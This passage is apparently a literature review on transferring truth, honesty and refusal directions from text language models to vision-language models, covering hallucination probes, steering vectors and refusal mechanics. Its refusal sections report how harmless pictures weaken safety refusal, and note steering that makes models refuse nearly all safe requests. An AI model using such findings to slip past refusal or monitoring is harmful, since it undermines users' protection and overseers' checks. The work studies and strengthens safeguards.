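Representation engineering looks for directions that correspond to broad concepts, such as honesty or fairness, and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. Tian and colleagues extended it from text models to a vision-language model, Idefics2-8B, using photographs from the COCO collection. They found the honesty direction in four steps:

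1. Show the model a photograph and tell it to pretend to be an honest person talking about the image. Do the same with a dishonest person.
2. Record the activations at each token of the response under both instructions.
3. Subtract the dishonest activations from the honest ones, and use principal component analysis to find the direction v along which these differences vary most.
4. Score any new token by the dot product of its activations with v.

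In the formula given for step 2, the same response text follows both instructions. The picture is also the same, so the differences can come only from the instruction. The vector v is therefore a direction for playing an honest or a dishonest person, and it does not necessarily separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Tian and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, one honest and one dishonest. The honest description scored high throughout, while the dishonest one scored low at false details such as an exaggerated length. But the false details appear only in the dishonest description, so the example can't fully separate the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of the dishonest role. They present heat maps of such scores for several concepts but don't report accuracy on held-out statements.

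They also offer a theory of why these directions are stable. In an attention head, each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the attention matrix A satisfies A**1** = **1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. They treat **1**, which is therefore an eigenvector of A, as the "backbone" of the model's activity and attribute differences between concepts to the other eigenvectors. But the eigenvectors of A have one entry per token, while v has one entry per activation dimension. A stable pattern across tokens doesn't imply that a direction in activation space keeps its meaning from one layer to the next, let alone from a parent model to its descendant. None of their directions came from a text-only parent.

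### Native probes for visual errors

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested more rigorously whether a multimodal model's activations reveal its visual errors. They trained probes to predict whether a model would hallucinate, using only activations from before it generated its first token. They compared three sources of activations in eight vision-language models: image features that had not yet mixed with any text, the visual tokens inside the language model, and the tokens of the question.

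The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 in Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4-VL and Molmo 7B. For most models, probes worked best on the question's tokens in late layers, which makes sense because those tokens can combine the question with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception, with an AUROC of about 0.79 from image features alone. Those features are the same whatever the question is, so the probe must have learned which pictures tend to go with errors, not whether a claim matches the picture. Recognising difficult inputs could also explain some of the other probes' success.

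A model can also answer correctly without using the image. Earlier researchers used the term "mirage" for cases where a model confidently answers a question about an image it wasn't given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the same behaviour when the image is there. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image as mirage-like if the two answers matched and had similar wording, and as non-mirage if the model objected to the missing image.

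To stop probes from relying on the topic, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and searched for pairs of wordings that had the same picture and meaning but opposite labels. Logistic regression classified single responses. A difference probe instead used the difference in activations between the two members of a pair. The accuracies in the residual stream were:

| Model | Probe | Radiology (VQA-RAD) | College subjects (MMMU-Pro) | Medical reasoning (MedXpertQA) |
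|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Logistic regression | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Difference | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | Logistic regression | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | Difference | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

A monitor normally has only one response, with no matched response to subtract from it, so it could not use the difference probes despite their impressive results. The logistic regression figures are closer to what a monitor could achieve, and some are only slightly better than guessing. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that would have guessed "no pneumonia" without the scan may still have examined the scan when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore call the label a behavioural proxy. They suggest that mirages take two forms, in which some models answer from patterns in the question and others construct false visual content,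 but they leave causal tests to future work.

What a hallucination probe detects depends on how the model makes mistakes. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, an independent researcher's post on LessWrong, describes asking LLaVA-1.5-7B whether there was a lamp in 39 pictures without one. The model answered yes every time, as it did for pictures with a lamp. Such a model hallucinates on these questions exactly when the object is absent, so a probe trained to detect hallucination would learn to detect absence. If a model errs mainly on blurry or crowded pictures, a probe trained on the same kind of labels could learn to detect difficulty instead.

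The choice of test questions matters too. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) trained probes on three multimodal models to detect which kind of input the model was favouring. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 when used to detect hallucinations on POPE, the set of questions about whether an object is present. But the test included only questions whose correct answer is "no", so every "yes" was a hallucination. A probe that predicted the model's answer, without any information about whether it was right, would have scored just as well.

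The lamp experiment gives a clearer sign that information about the picture is readable even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it. The researcher used the activations of the visual tokens to rank all 32,000 words in the model's vocabulary. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, compared with 111 for the absent lamp when the question mentioned it and 430 for absent objects that the question didn't mention. When the question offered a choice between the lamp and the object in the picture, the model picked correctly 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog. This is a small experiment on one older model, but the results are hard to explain unless the model had encoded what was in the picture.

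All these probes and readouts were developed on multimodal models, as was the "truthful direction" that *TruthPrInt* (2025) learned from the internal states of vision-language models to reduce hallucination. They show that information about visual errors is readable, but not that a truth direction learned from text carries over to images.

### When the image and the text disagree

To judge "The banana is yellow" against a picture, a model has to represent what the picture shows, what the sentence claims, and whether they match. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) tested each separately in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* They gave mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", to four models with about 7 billion parameters each, and asked the models to report either the picture or the caption.

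On Pascal VOC, a collection of pictures of common objects, linear probes could recover both the object in the picture and the one in the caption after the early layers, whichever object the question asked about. A third probe classified picture-caption pairs as matching or mismatched. Its accuracy rose through the layers and approached 100% at the end. It peaked later than the other two, as one would expect if the model compares the two objects after recognising them.

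The matching probe is a native grounding probe. If some objects were more common in the pictures than in the randomly chosen false captions, the probe could get some information from the caption alone, but that information would be available from the start and couldn't easily explain the steady rise. The question also wasn't about whether the picture and caption matched, so the models seem to make simple comparisons of this kind without being asked. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read grounding from a plain statement.

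A model that can represent a mismatch between a picture and its caption may still report the wrong one. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to report what the picture showed even when the question asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL tended to report the caption on the small, low-resolution CIFAR images but did well on most other datasets. Hua and colleagues also clustered the final-layer activations. When the clusters matched the requested source more closely than the misleading one, the models usually answered correctly (r = 0.94).

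Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, explain such differences with a formula for the model's preference s between the text's answer and the image's answer:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀.

Here e_T and e_V are the amounts by which the text and the image, each on its own, shift the log-odds towards the text's answer. The weights β_T and β_V are fitted for each model and dataset, and π₀ is the model's preference when it has neither source. Suppose a passage describes a grey sky (e_T = 5), the picture shows a blue sky (e_V = −3), and the model has no prior preference (π₀ = 0). With weights of 0.7 for text and 1 for images, s = 0.7×5 − 1×3 = 0.5. The model follows the text even though it weights images more heavily, because the passage is stronger evidence than the picture.

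The formula's weights were fitted on examples where at most one source was degraded, by blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. When both sources were degraded, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in four models' preferences, while a rule that follows the more confident source explained 45% to 61%. Reports that models "trust text" or "trust images" may therefore reflect the strength of the evidence in each test as much as a fixed bias.

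The blue banana differs from these tests because the conflicting information comes from the model's memory, not from a caption. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied this kind of conflict in eleven models, using pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. Of the cases where a model gave the expected answer without the picture, 64% to 82% switched to the correct answer with it. Clearer pictures and weaker expectations both made a switch more likely, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases.

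Lietzow and colleagues found that models can also rely too much on the picture. Five models answered 86% to 96% of questions correctly when asked about the colour in the picture, or when the object had its normal colour. When shown a recoloured object and asked what colour such objects usually are, they answered only 18% to 56% correctly, mostly because they reported the colour they saw. Depending on the question, a picture of a recoloured strawberry can therefore reveal that a model ignored the image or that it failed to recall the usual colour.

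The stored colour also depended on a small set of attention heads. Switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads made the models answer with the visible colour instead of the usual one in 68% to 96% of the cases they had answered correctly. When the question was about the visible colour, switching off the same heads changed the answer in at most 7.5% of cases. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that, in both LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3, more than half of the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer were the same across two datasets.

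### Where in the model to place the probe

A probe can miss what the picture shows because it reads too early a layer, as Rajaram and colleagues' experiment suggested. To find the layers where visual information reaches the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell copied activations from a run with a grey version of the picture into a run with the original, a few layers at a time. Copying changed the answer only at the visual tokens in early layers, and mainly at the position just before the answer in late layers. The shift came between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, and at 58% in LLaVA-1.5-7B (around layer 19 of 32).

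Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from layer 15 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, about 38% of the way through. At that relative depth in a multimodal model, the last token of "The banana is yellow" may already encode a judgment based on what the model learned in training, before most of the information from the image reaches it. In some models, part of that information passes through earlier tokens of the question, so the best layer to probe could also depend on which token the probe reads.

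Some directions respond to visual evidence once it reaches the answer position. Vankadaru and DuTell measured whether a middle layer's activations at that position pointed more towards the output weights for the image's answer or for the expected one. Without any training, this predicted the model's eventual choice with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 at layer 20 of the three LLaVA models they tested. The directions for words like "eagle" and "parrot" therefore apply to images as well as text. But the method isn't a truth probe, because it predicts the model's choice whether that choice is right or wrong.

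### False claims in a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and they can make a false claim about the image early on. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested how ten models handle such claims. They used questions that each model could answer correctly by itself, about natural scenes, charts and mathematics problems printed as images. They began the model's reasoning with a false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a bathroom's walls, and let the model continue with the image still available.

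On natural scenes, the models recovered and gave the right answer only 50% of the time. Accuracy was 94% after a neutral opening sentence, so the interruption itself didn't cause the errors. When a written description replaced the picture, recovery rose to 86%. Uncertainty about the image alone doesn't explain the failures, since the models recovered only 47.5% of the time on questions they had answered with more than 99% confidence beforehand. Gemma-4-26B recovered most often, at 84%, and ERNIE-4.5-VL least often, at 16%.

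Compared with natural scenes, recovery from images was better on charts (69%) and mathematics (78%), where a wrong number is more likely to contradict the rest of the problem. A wrong wall colour is plausible, so world knowledge can't reveal the error. Natural scenes are therefore a good model for the hardest claims a truth probe would face.

Models that adopted the false claim still attended to the object in question, but their reasoning almost never expressed doubt about the claim. Lyu and colleagues found that forcing more attention to the image didn't help, while training on examples of successful recovery did. The models could evidently attend to an object without comparing it to what they had written. If that comparison never happens inside the model, there is no result for a probe to detect, however good its direction is. If it does happen but doesn't affect the answer, a probe could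 catch the error before the user sees it. Attention patterns and written reasoning aren't enough to tell which of these is happening.

Older models show a cruder version of the problem when the false claim comes from the user. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of visually absurd statements and Qwen-VL-chat accepted 75%. LLaVA almost never changed its answer when Thube reversed a statement, for example by swapping "left" and "right". A probe trained on such a model's activations near the answer could easily pick up a general readiness to agree, rather than whether the statement is true in general or true of the image.

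### A text-trained probe tested on speech

The closest existing test of a text-trained probe on another kind of input uses speech. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local or Escalate?*, wanted a voice assistant to answer easy questions itself and pass hard ones to a stronger model. They gave MiniCPM-o 4.5, which handles text, images and speech, 600 questions both as typed text and as synthetic speech. They trained a probe on the activations from the typed questions to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, then applied the probe to the spoken versions.

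In the first nine layers, the probes barely worked on speech, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. From layer 19 onwards, about 55% of the way through the model, they scored between 0.81 and 0.87. Probes in two other speech models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen2.5-Omni, also improved with depth, reaching 0.80 and 0.83. A direction learned from text can therefore remain useful for input that isn't text.

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) suggests why. In speech models that began as text models and then trained on mixed speech and text, the activations for a spoken word align closely with those for the written word. The word can be read from the intermediate layers, as if the model were converting speech to text. In the middle layers, the activations for a spoken question may therefore be similar enough to those for a typed one for the same probe to work.

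Images are a harder case than speech because a picture can change whether a claim is correct. Speaking the sentence "The banana is yellow" leaves the claim unchanged, but showing a picture of a banana can make it true or false. The probe in He and colleagues' experiment only had to recognise a question that could also have been given as text. It also predicted when the model would fail, not whether a statement was true. They trained and tested it within a single multimodal model, so the experiment didn't test transfer from a text-only parent.

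Two other studies tested related kinds of transfer. *HalluWord* (2026) transferred hallucination probes between six vision-language models, using ridge regression to align the models' activations on unlabelled responses. Without any hallucination labels from the new model, the probes identified hallucinated words with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 49% to 54%. These probes judged claims about images, but they came from models that were already multimodal. Choi and colleagues started from text-only parent models, but they transferred a Truth Score for each attention head rather than a direction.

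### Lost meaning or no grounding in the first place

If someone runs the blue banana test and the parent model's probe fails, there are two obvious explanations. Multimodal training may have changed the model so much that the old direction no longer tracks truth. Or the direction may be intact but never have represented grounding, because it was derived from sentences about the world with no context to agree or disagree with.

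The explanations make different predictions for text. If the direction lost its meaning, the probe should also do badly on text-only claims such as "Paris is in Japan" in the multimodal model. If the direction never represented grounding, the probe should still work on those claims, and it should follow world knowledge when a picture is unusual. For example, it would consistently rank "The banana is yellow" above "The banana is blue" even when the pictured banana is blue, so its AUROC for grounding on unusual pictures would be close to 0, not 0.5. Such a score would be good evidence that the direction had survived.

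Researchers can also test the parent model for grounding by describing the picture in words. For example, they can give it the sentence "The bowl holds one blue banana" and then use its probe to score "The banana is yellow". If the probe scores that claim as true, multimodal training can't be the cause of the same mistake with a picture.

Existing results favour the view that simple truth probes never measured whether a claim matches an image. Probes for well-known facts usually still work after further text-only training, and multimodal training changes most of the parent model's text features only slightly. Probes also fail when the weights stay the same, as Azizian and colleagues found when they switched text tasks and Poulis and colleagues found when they put a question before the statement. Moving from city names to pictures is a bigger change than either. Because "banana" and "yellow"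 are closely associated, any part of the direction that tracks association would also push the score the wrong way when the pictured banana isn't yellow.

An AUROC near 0.5 would be harder to interpret. The probe might be reading a layer that the visual evidence hasn't reached, or the model might not have compared the sentence with the picture, or even recognised the object. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes vision-language models whose image-text training left out certain concepts, such as zebras. The language model and the image encoder could each represent zebras, but the combined model didn't recognise one in a picture. If a native probe also fails on the same pictures, the parent's direction may not be the cause.

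A probe's success on unusual pictures would be more surprising and informative than failure, because neither world knowledge nor association could explain the success. Word probability still could, since a picture of a blue banana makes "blue" a likely word to follow "The banana is". Marks and Tegmark's direction that separates likely from unlikely text would therefore again be a useful baseline.

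## Steering a multimodal model with directions from text

A direction that detects truth accurately may still steer a model poorly, as the domain-general truth directions did in text-only models. One possible reason is that later layers don't use the activations that the probe relies on.

Suppose a model stores truth in two activations, which average (2, 2) for true statements and (0, 0) for false ones, and later layers use only the first to choose the answer. The noise in the activations is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The most accurate linear probe divides each activation's difference in means by its variance, so its weights are 2/9 and 2/0.25, or about 0.22 and 8. It relies mostly on the second activation, which has no effect on the answer. The difference of means, (2, 2), is a less accurate classifier, but if both vectors are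 scaled to length 1, adding it moves the first activation about 25 times as far as adding the probe's weights.

A vector can also fail because of where the researcher adds it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) confirms that visual information moves to the text tokens at intermediate layers, after which changing the image tokens no longer affects the answer. A vector added to the image tokens after that point should therefore have little effect, even if its direction still means what it did in the parent language model.

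### Visual concepts from the parent's text

Gan and colleagues ran the most direct test of steering across multimodal training and presented it at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 meeting. They took vectors from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and added them unchanged to PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B respectively. They used the "red" vector described earlier as a demonstration, and their main experiments used broader concepts, chiefly spatial relations and counting.

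For each concept, they wrote a small set of sentences and marked the word that expressed it, such as a word for position. They then extracted a vector in three ways:

- Mean shift subtracts the average activation of the other words in the sentences from the average activation of the marked words.
- Linear probing first compresses the activations to half as many dimensions as there are sentences. A classifier learns to separate marked words from the others, and its weights, converted back to full width, become the vector.
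- The third method uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the parents. It finds the features that respond most to the marked words, has the language model o3-mini discard irrelevant ones, and averages the rest. Fewer than 10 features per layer remained for each concept, out of 16,000 for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama.

These vectors represent visual concepts, not truth. The mean-shift vector for spatial relations contrasts words for position with their neighbours, so "left" and "right" would both fall on the same side of the contrast, and adding the vector would not favour the correct one. If it improves accuracy, that is probably because it makes the model rely more on spatial information the model already has.

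Gan and colleagues added each vector at one layer, to the text tokens, the image tokens or both, but never to the output. They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a collection of questions about pictures, and tested the result on 150 others. For PaliGemma2-3B, the search covered 16 layers and six strengths. Mean shift worked best overall, with these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

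| Model and task | Accuracy without steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, spatial relations | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, spatial relations | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, spatial relations | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
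| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

The other two methods were less reliable. The autoencoder vectors gave the largest gain on counting, 3.3 points in PaliGemma2-3B, but they lowered PaliGemma2-10B's spatial accuracy by 0.7 points when added to text tokens, and the probe vectors lowered it by 2.0 points. Written instructions did no better, since the best of 30 prompts lowered spatial accuracy by 2.0 points in both PaliGemma2 models and raised it by 2.0 points in Idefics3.

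With 150 questions, each answer is worth 0.67 points, so the largest gain is 11 questions and most of the gains on counting are one to four. The strength of the evidence from an 11-question gain depends on how many correct answers steering made wrong. Chance would produce such a lopsided result about 0.1% of the time if steering corrected 11 answers and made none wrong, but about 6% of the time if it corrected 20 and made 9 wrong. The spatial gains are more persuasive together than separately, because mean shift on text tokens helped all three models.

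They then tested the same layers and strengths on five other datasets, choosing only the type of token again, on 25 to 50 examples. Mean shift raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 6.0 for autoencoder vectors, 3.9 for probe vectors and 1.0 for prompts. Accuracy again fell in some cases. The probe vector, for example, lowered PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy by 3.1 points on one set of spatial questions. On CLEVR, which asks about computer-generated shapes, mean shift raised Idefics3's counting accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without that result, mean shift's average gain would be about 5.7 points.

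A vector from the parent model can't supply information about a particular picture, so Idefics3 must already have encoded enough to count most of the shapes. Without steering, it also scored higher on Super-CLEVR, a harder dataset, than on CLEVR, at 66.5%. Its errors on CLEVR therefore probably had some cause other than a failure to detect the shapes. Steering may have corrected that problem rather than improved counting in general, since the same method added only 2.0 points on Super-CLEVR.

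The vectors' effects were not very specific either. In PaliGemma2-3B, the attribute vector also improved answers about spatial relations, as did the entity vector to a lesser extent. Gan and colleagues suggest that both vectors may help the model identify the objects in the question. Alternatively, a search over many settings might find one where almost any loosely related vector helps. Testing random vectors of the same length, tuned with the same search, would distinguish these explanations better than the comparison with prompts does.

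Despite these reservations, the study is good evidence that multimodal training kept directions from the parent model usable. If training had rotated the whole space, the old vectors would have pointed in nearly arbitrary directions, and consistent spatial gains in three models would be surprising. It is less clear how much of the vectors' effect survived, because Gan and colleagues left the comparison with vectors extracted from the multimodal models to future work.

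The results for image tokens are weaker, and close to those of Rajaram and colleagues, whose text-derived vectors did no better than random ones on visual tokens. In the new experiments, mean shift on image tokens changed spatial accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, or at most five questions. Depending on the architecture, steering only the text tokens can also change the image tokens. PaliGemma2's image and question tokens attend to each other, so steering the question can change the image tokens in later layers. In Idefics3, tokens can't attend to later ones, so steering the question doesn't affect the image tokens when the image comes first. Idefics3 still gained 6.7 points, so a text-derived vector can help without changing how the model processes the image tokens.

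### Vectors that reduce hallucination

An earlier method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), targets something much closer to truth, but its vectors don't come from a parent model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced VTI, which adds one set of vectors to the image encoder and another to the language model.

For the image encoder, they made 50 copies of each picture with different random patches covered, averaged the encoder's activations over the copies, and subtracted its activations for the original. This was meant to move the encoder towards features that stay stable under small changes to the picture. For the language model, they took accurate captions and had a GPT model write hallucinated versions. They ran the multimodal model on the picture with each caption and subtracted the activations for the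 hallucinated caption from those for the accurate one. In both cases, they used principal component analysis over the examples to get the final direction, and 50 examples were enough for all their tests.

The "textual" vectors are therefore textual only in the sense that they act on the language model. They come from a contrast in grounding, computed in the multimodal model with the picture present. Their success shows that a grounding direction from the multimodal model itself can steer it, but not whether the parent model's truth direction can.

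In LLaVA-1.5, VTI raised accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 86.5%. The share of picture descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture fell from 51.0% to 35.8%. The textual vectors alone lowered this share to 41.0%, and the visual vectors alone lowered it to 43.2%. The textual vectors also shifted the model's attention from its own text towards the image tokens, which fits the idea that they make the model rely more on the picture.

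VTI may improve descriptions partly by making them shorter. In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and found that VTI shortened LLaVA-1.5's descriptions by 19%, from an average length of 98.7 to 80.3. The share of descriptions containing an absent object fell by 17%, from 48.8% to 40.7%. To find out why descriptions became shorter, they made the model follow a fixed text and compared its score for stopping at each step with its score for the most likely next word. VTI narrowed the gap at every step, making the model more likely to stop. Liu and colleagues had found a smaller reduction in length, from 102.2 to 93.8, after choosing steering strengths partly to keep lengths similar.

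Length can't explain the POPE results, because the answers are only "yes" or "no". In the later tests, VTI still raised accuracy on the hardest COCO questions from 75.6% to 83.4%. The vectors apparently have both a useful effect on grounding and an unwanted effect on when the model stops writing. A truth vector from a text-only parent could have similar side effects, so a fair test would also check the length and fluency of the model's output.

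### Honesty vectors from a parent

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used an honesty or truthfulness vector from a text-only model to steer a multimodal model built from it, though researchers have done closely related work.

In text-only models, honesty vectors can have large effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of applying them to Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK honesty benchmark. The three methods raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on statistics. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also reports improved honesty on MASK in several model families. Spreading the steering over many layers worked better than concentrating the same total amount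 in one.

In multimodal work, researchers extract the vectors from the multimodal model itself, as Tian and colleagues did with their honesty direction. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts questions into clusters and computes a vector for each cluster from the model's hallucinated and correct outputs. For each new question, it uses the vector from the most similar cluster. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) describes a vector based on differences between pictures instead of answers, computed by subtracting the average activation for ordinary pictures, such as a yellow banana, from the average for altered ones, such as a blue banana. This vector might represent agreement with the picture, or simply that the picture is unusual.

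A test of the parent's truth vector would need a different measure of success from the one used for spatial relations. The vector captures the difference between true and false statements, so adding it pushes the model to treat any claim as true, whatever the picture shows. Suppose a model judges 50 correct and 50 incorrect claims about pictures, and accepts 40 of the correct ones and 10 of the incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 80%. If the truth vector makes it accept 48 and 25, accuracy falls to 73%, even though the vector has the same effect as in the parent. The test should therefore measure how far the vector shifts the model's verdicts, compared with the shift from a native vector.

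An honesty vector, extracted using instructions to be honest or dishonest, could improve accuracy only on questions where the model represents the right answer but would otherwise give a different one. If the model has misperceived the picture, an answer that honestly reflects what it represents would still be wrong.

### Refusal directions and the effect of a picture

Researchers have studied refusal much more thoroughly. In the main studies, they compute a direction from a multimodal model's activations on text prompts, then test whether it works on image input in the same model. These studies don't test whether a direction from the parent language model survived multimodal training.

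In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) took the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful text requests it refused and on harmless ones it accepted. They scaled this difference to a unit vector d and replaced each activation h with h + α(h·d)d. With α = 1, this doubles the activation's projection on d, so a projection of 3 becomes 6 and one of −2 becomes −4. The method should therefore strengthen whichever response the model was already more likely to give.

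Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B were asked to caption safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, steering with the direction from text made the models refuse to caption more of the unsafe pictures than of the safe ones, so the direction carried over to images. But the models also refused many safe requests. Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10.

The cause was a component that the activations for all the pictures shared. It gave both safe and unsafe pictures a strong projection towards refusal, so the method amplified refusal for both. To estimate this component, D'Incà and colleagues averaged the activations for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. They then subtracted the average from every activation. This moved the activations for safe pictures towards those for text requests that the models had accepted, and the activations for unsafe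 pictures towards those for requests the models had refused.

Their full method steers only inputs that still lean towards refusal after the subtraction. The percentages of pictures refused with and without the subtraction were:

| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, steered without subtraction | Unsafe, steered with subtraction | Safe, steered without subtraction | Safe, steered with subtraction |
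|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 26.4% | 43.3% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 97.1% | 68.1% | 99.2% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 72.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 10.3% |

Without steering, the three models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures. The method usually had little effect on other abilities, but Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on a test of college-level questions fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

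The subtraction improves separation, which D'Incà and colleagues measured as the average cosine similarity between unsafe pictures and the refusal direction, minus the average for safe ones. Suppose a safe picture has activations (5, 20) and an unsafe one (7, 20), where the first entry is the projection on the refusal direction. Their cosines with that direction are 0.24 and 0.33, a gap of 0.09. If neutral images average (6, 20), subtracting that average leaves (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with cosines of −1 and 1, a gap of 2.

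But the subtraction leaves the difference between the two projections at 2, so a linear probe's AUROC would not change. The subtraction only moves the zero point, which matters for a steering method that depends on the sign of the projection. For a truth probe, a neutral image could therefore help correct the threshold but not the ranking.

### When pictures weaken refusal

Models often refuse less when a request comes with a picture. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues tested harmful questions that were paired with harmless pictures but made sense without them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of the questions when the pictures were included, 5.5% when captions replaced the pictures, and 1.9% when the questions appeared alone. The model's activations for inputs with and without a picture formed clearly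 separate clusters.

They corrected this displacement by adding the difference between the activations for the text alone, h_t, and those for the text with a meaningless image, h_c:

h* = h + α(h_t − h_c).

Computing this correction separately for each question reduced LLaVA's unsafe responses from 61.5% to 3.2%. A single correction for the whole dataset reduced them to 5.4%. Performance on two general tests fell by at most about two points.

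That is a large recovery without any new training, which suggests that the model's ability to refuse was still there. But the questions were harmful on their own, so refusing them didn't require judging the picture. The formula also nearly deletes the picture in some cases. If the picture is blank, h equals h_c, and with α = 1 the corrected activation is h_t.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, tested more directly whether the refusal mechanism still worked. They used 972 matched requests from MM-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark that expresses the same intent in text and in text with a picture. From the text versions, they computed a direction from safe requests towards refused unsafe ones. They then moved the activations of 50 safe requests with pictures along this direction and, as a control, by the same distance at a right angle to it. The refusal rates were:

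| Model | Unsafe, text only | Unsafe, with picture | Safe, with picture, moved towards refusal | Safe, with picture, moved at a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 78% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 92% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 82% | 0% |

Moving the activations in the opposite direction produced refusal rates of 0% to 8%. The refusal direction therefore still affected later layers when a picture was present. A probe could not have provided this evidence about what the model uses.

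The high rates in the fourth column partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues chose the distance. They measured how far they had to move each of 20 safe requests with pictures before the model refused, then took the median, so a rate of at least about 50% is built into the procedure. The comparison with equally large movements in other directions is more informative, as is the fact that such a distance existed in every model.

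Most unsafe requests with pictures didn't reach this distance, beyond which the model tends to refuse. In Qwen2.5-VL, 42.6% of them did, compared with 91.6% of unsafe text requests. In LLaVA, none did, compared with 31.9% of text requests. The inherited mechanism was intact, but requests with pictures activated it less, even though the models usually understood them. Between 83% and 98% of the responses that weren't refusals engaged at least partly with the unsafe intent.

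This seems to contradict the finding that pictures project strongly towards refusal. The two groups used different models and kinds of request, which may fully explain the difference. But both findings could also hold in one model, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the refusal point separately for text and for inputs with pictures. Suppose safe text projects to 0, unsafe text to 10, and the model refuses text above 6. With pictures, safe requests project to 7 and unsafe ones to 9, but the model refuses only above 12. Every request with a picture then projects further towards refusal than safe text does, but the model refuses none of them. A monitor that used the text threshold of 6 would flag them all.

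The strength of the effect also depends on the layer. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests whose danger is apparent only from the picture. They subtracted the average activation for these requests from the average for openly harmful text. Adding this difference generally increased refusal of both risky and harmless requests, but at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B it affected the risky ones much more. These layers come shortly before those where a direction most strongly triggers refusal, which suggests that steering earlier can help the model assess the risk rather than just make it refuse.

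A weaker response to pictures can also have different causes. Among 200 failures that Xiao and colleagues examined in Qwen3-VL, the model appeared to overlook the danger in 37%. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous object without recognising what it implied. Even when a model recognises the danger, it may not refuse. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that VisionReasoner-7B wrote reasoning in favour of refusal for 64.5% of one set of harmful requests, but refused fewer than 1% in its final answers.

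### From refusal to truth

The refusal results show that an image can shift a model's activations without destroying the refusal direction or its effect on later layers. The same could happen with a truth direction. If adding a truth vector seems to have lost its effect, the vector may only need to be scaled up. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same size would test whether the effect is specific to truth.

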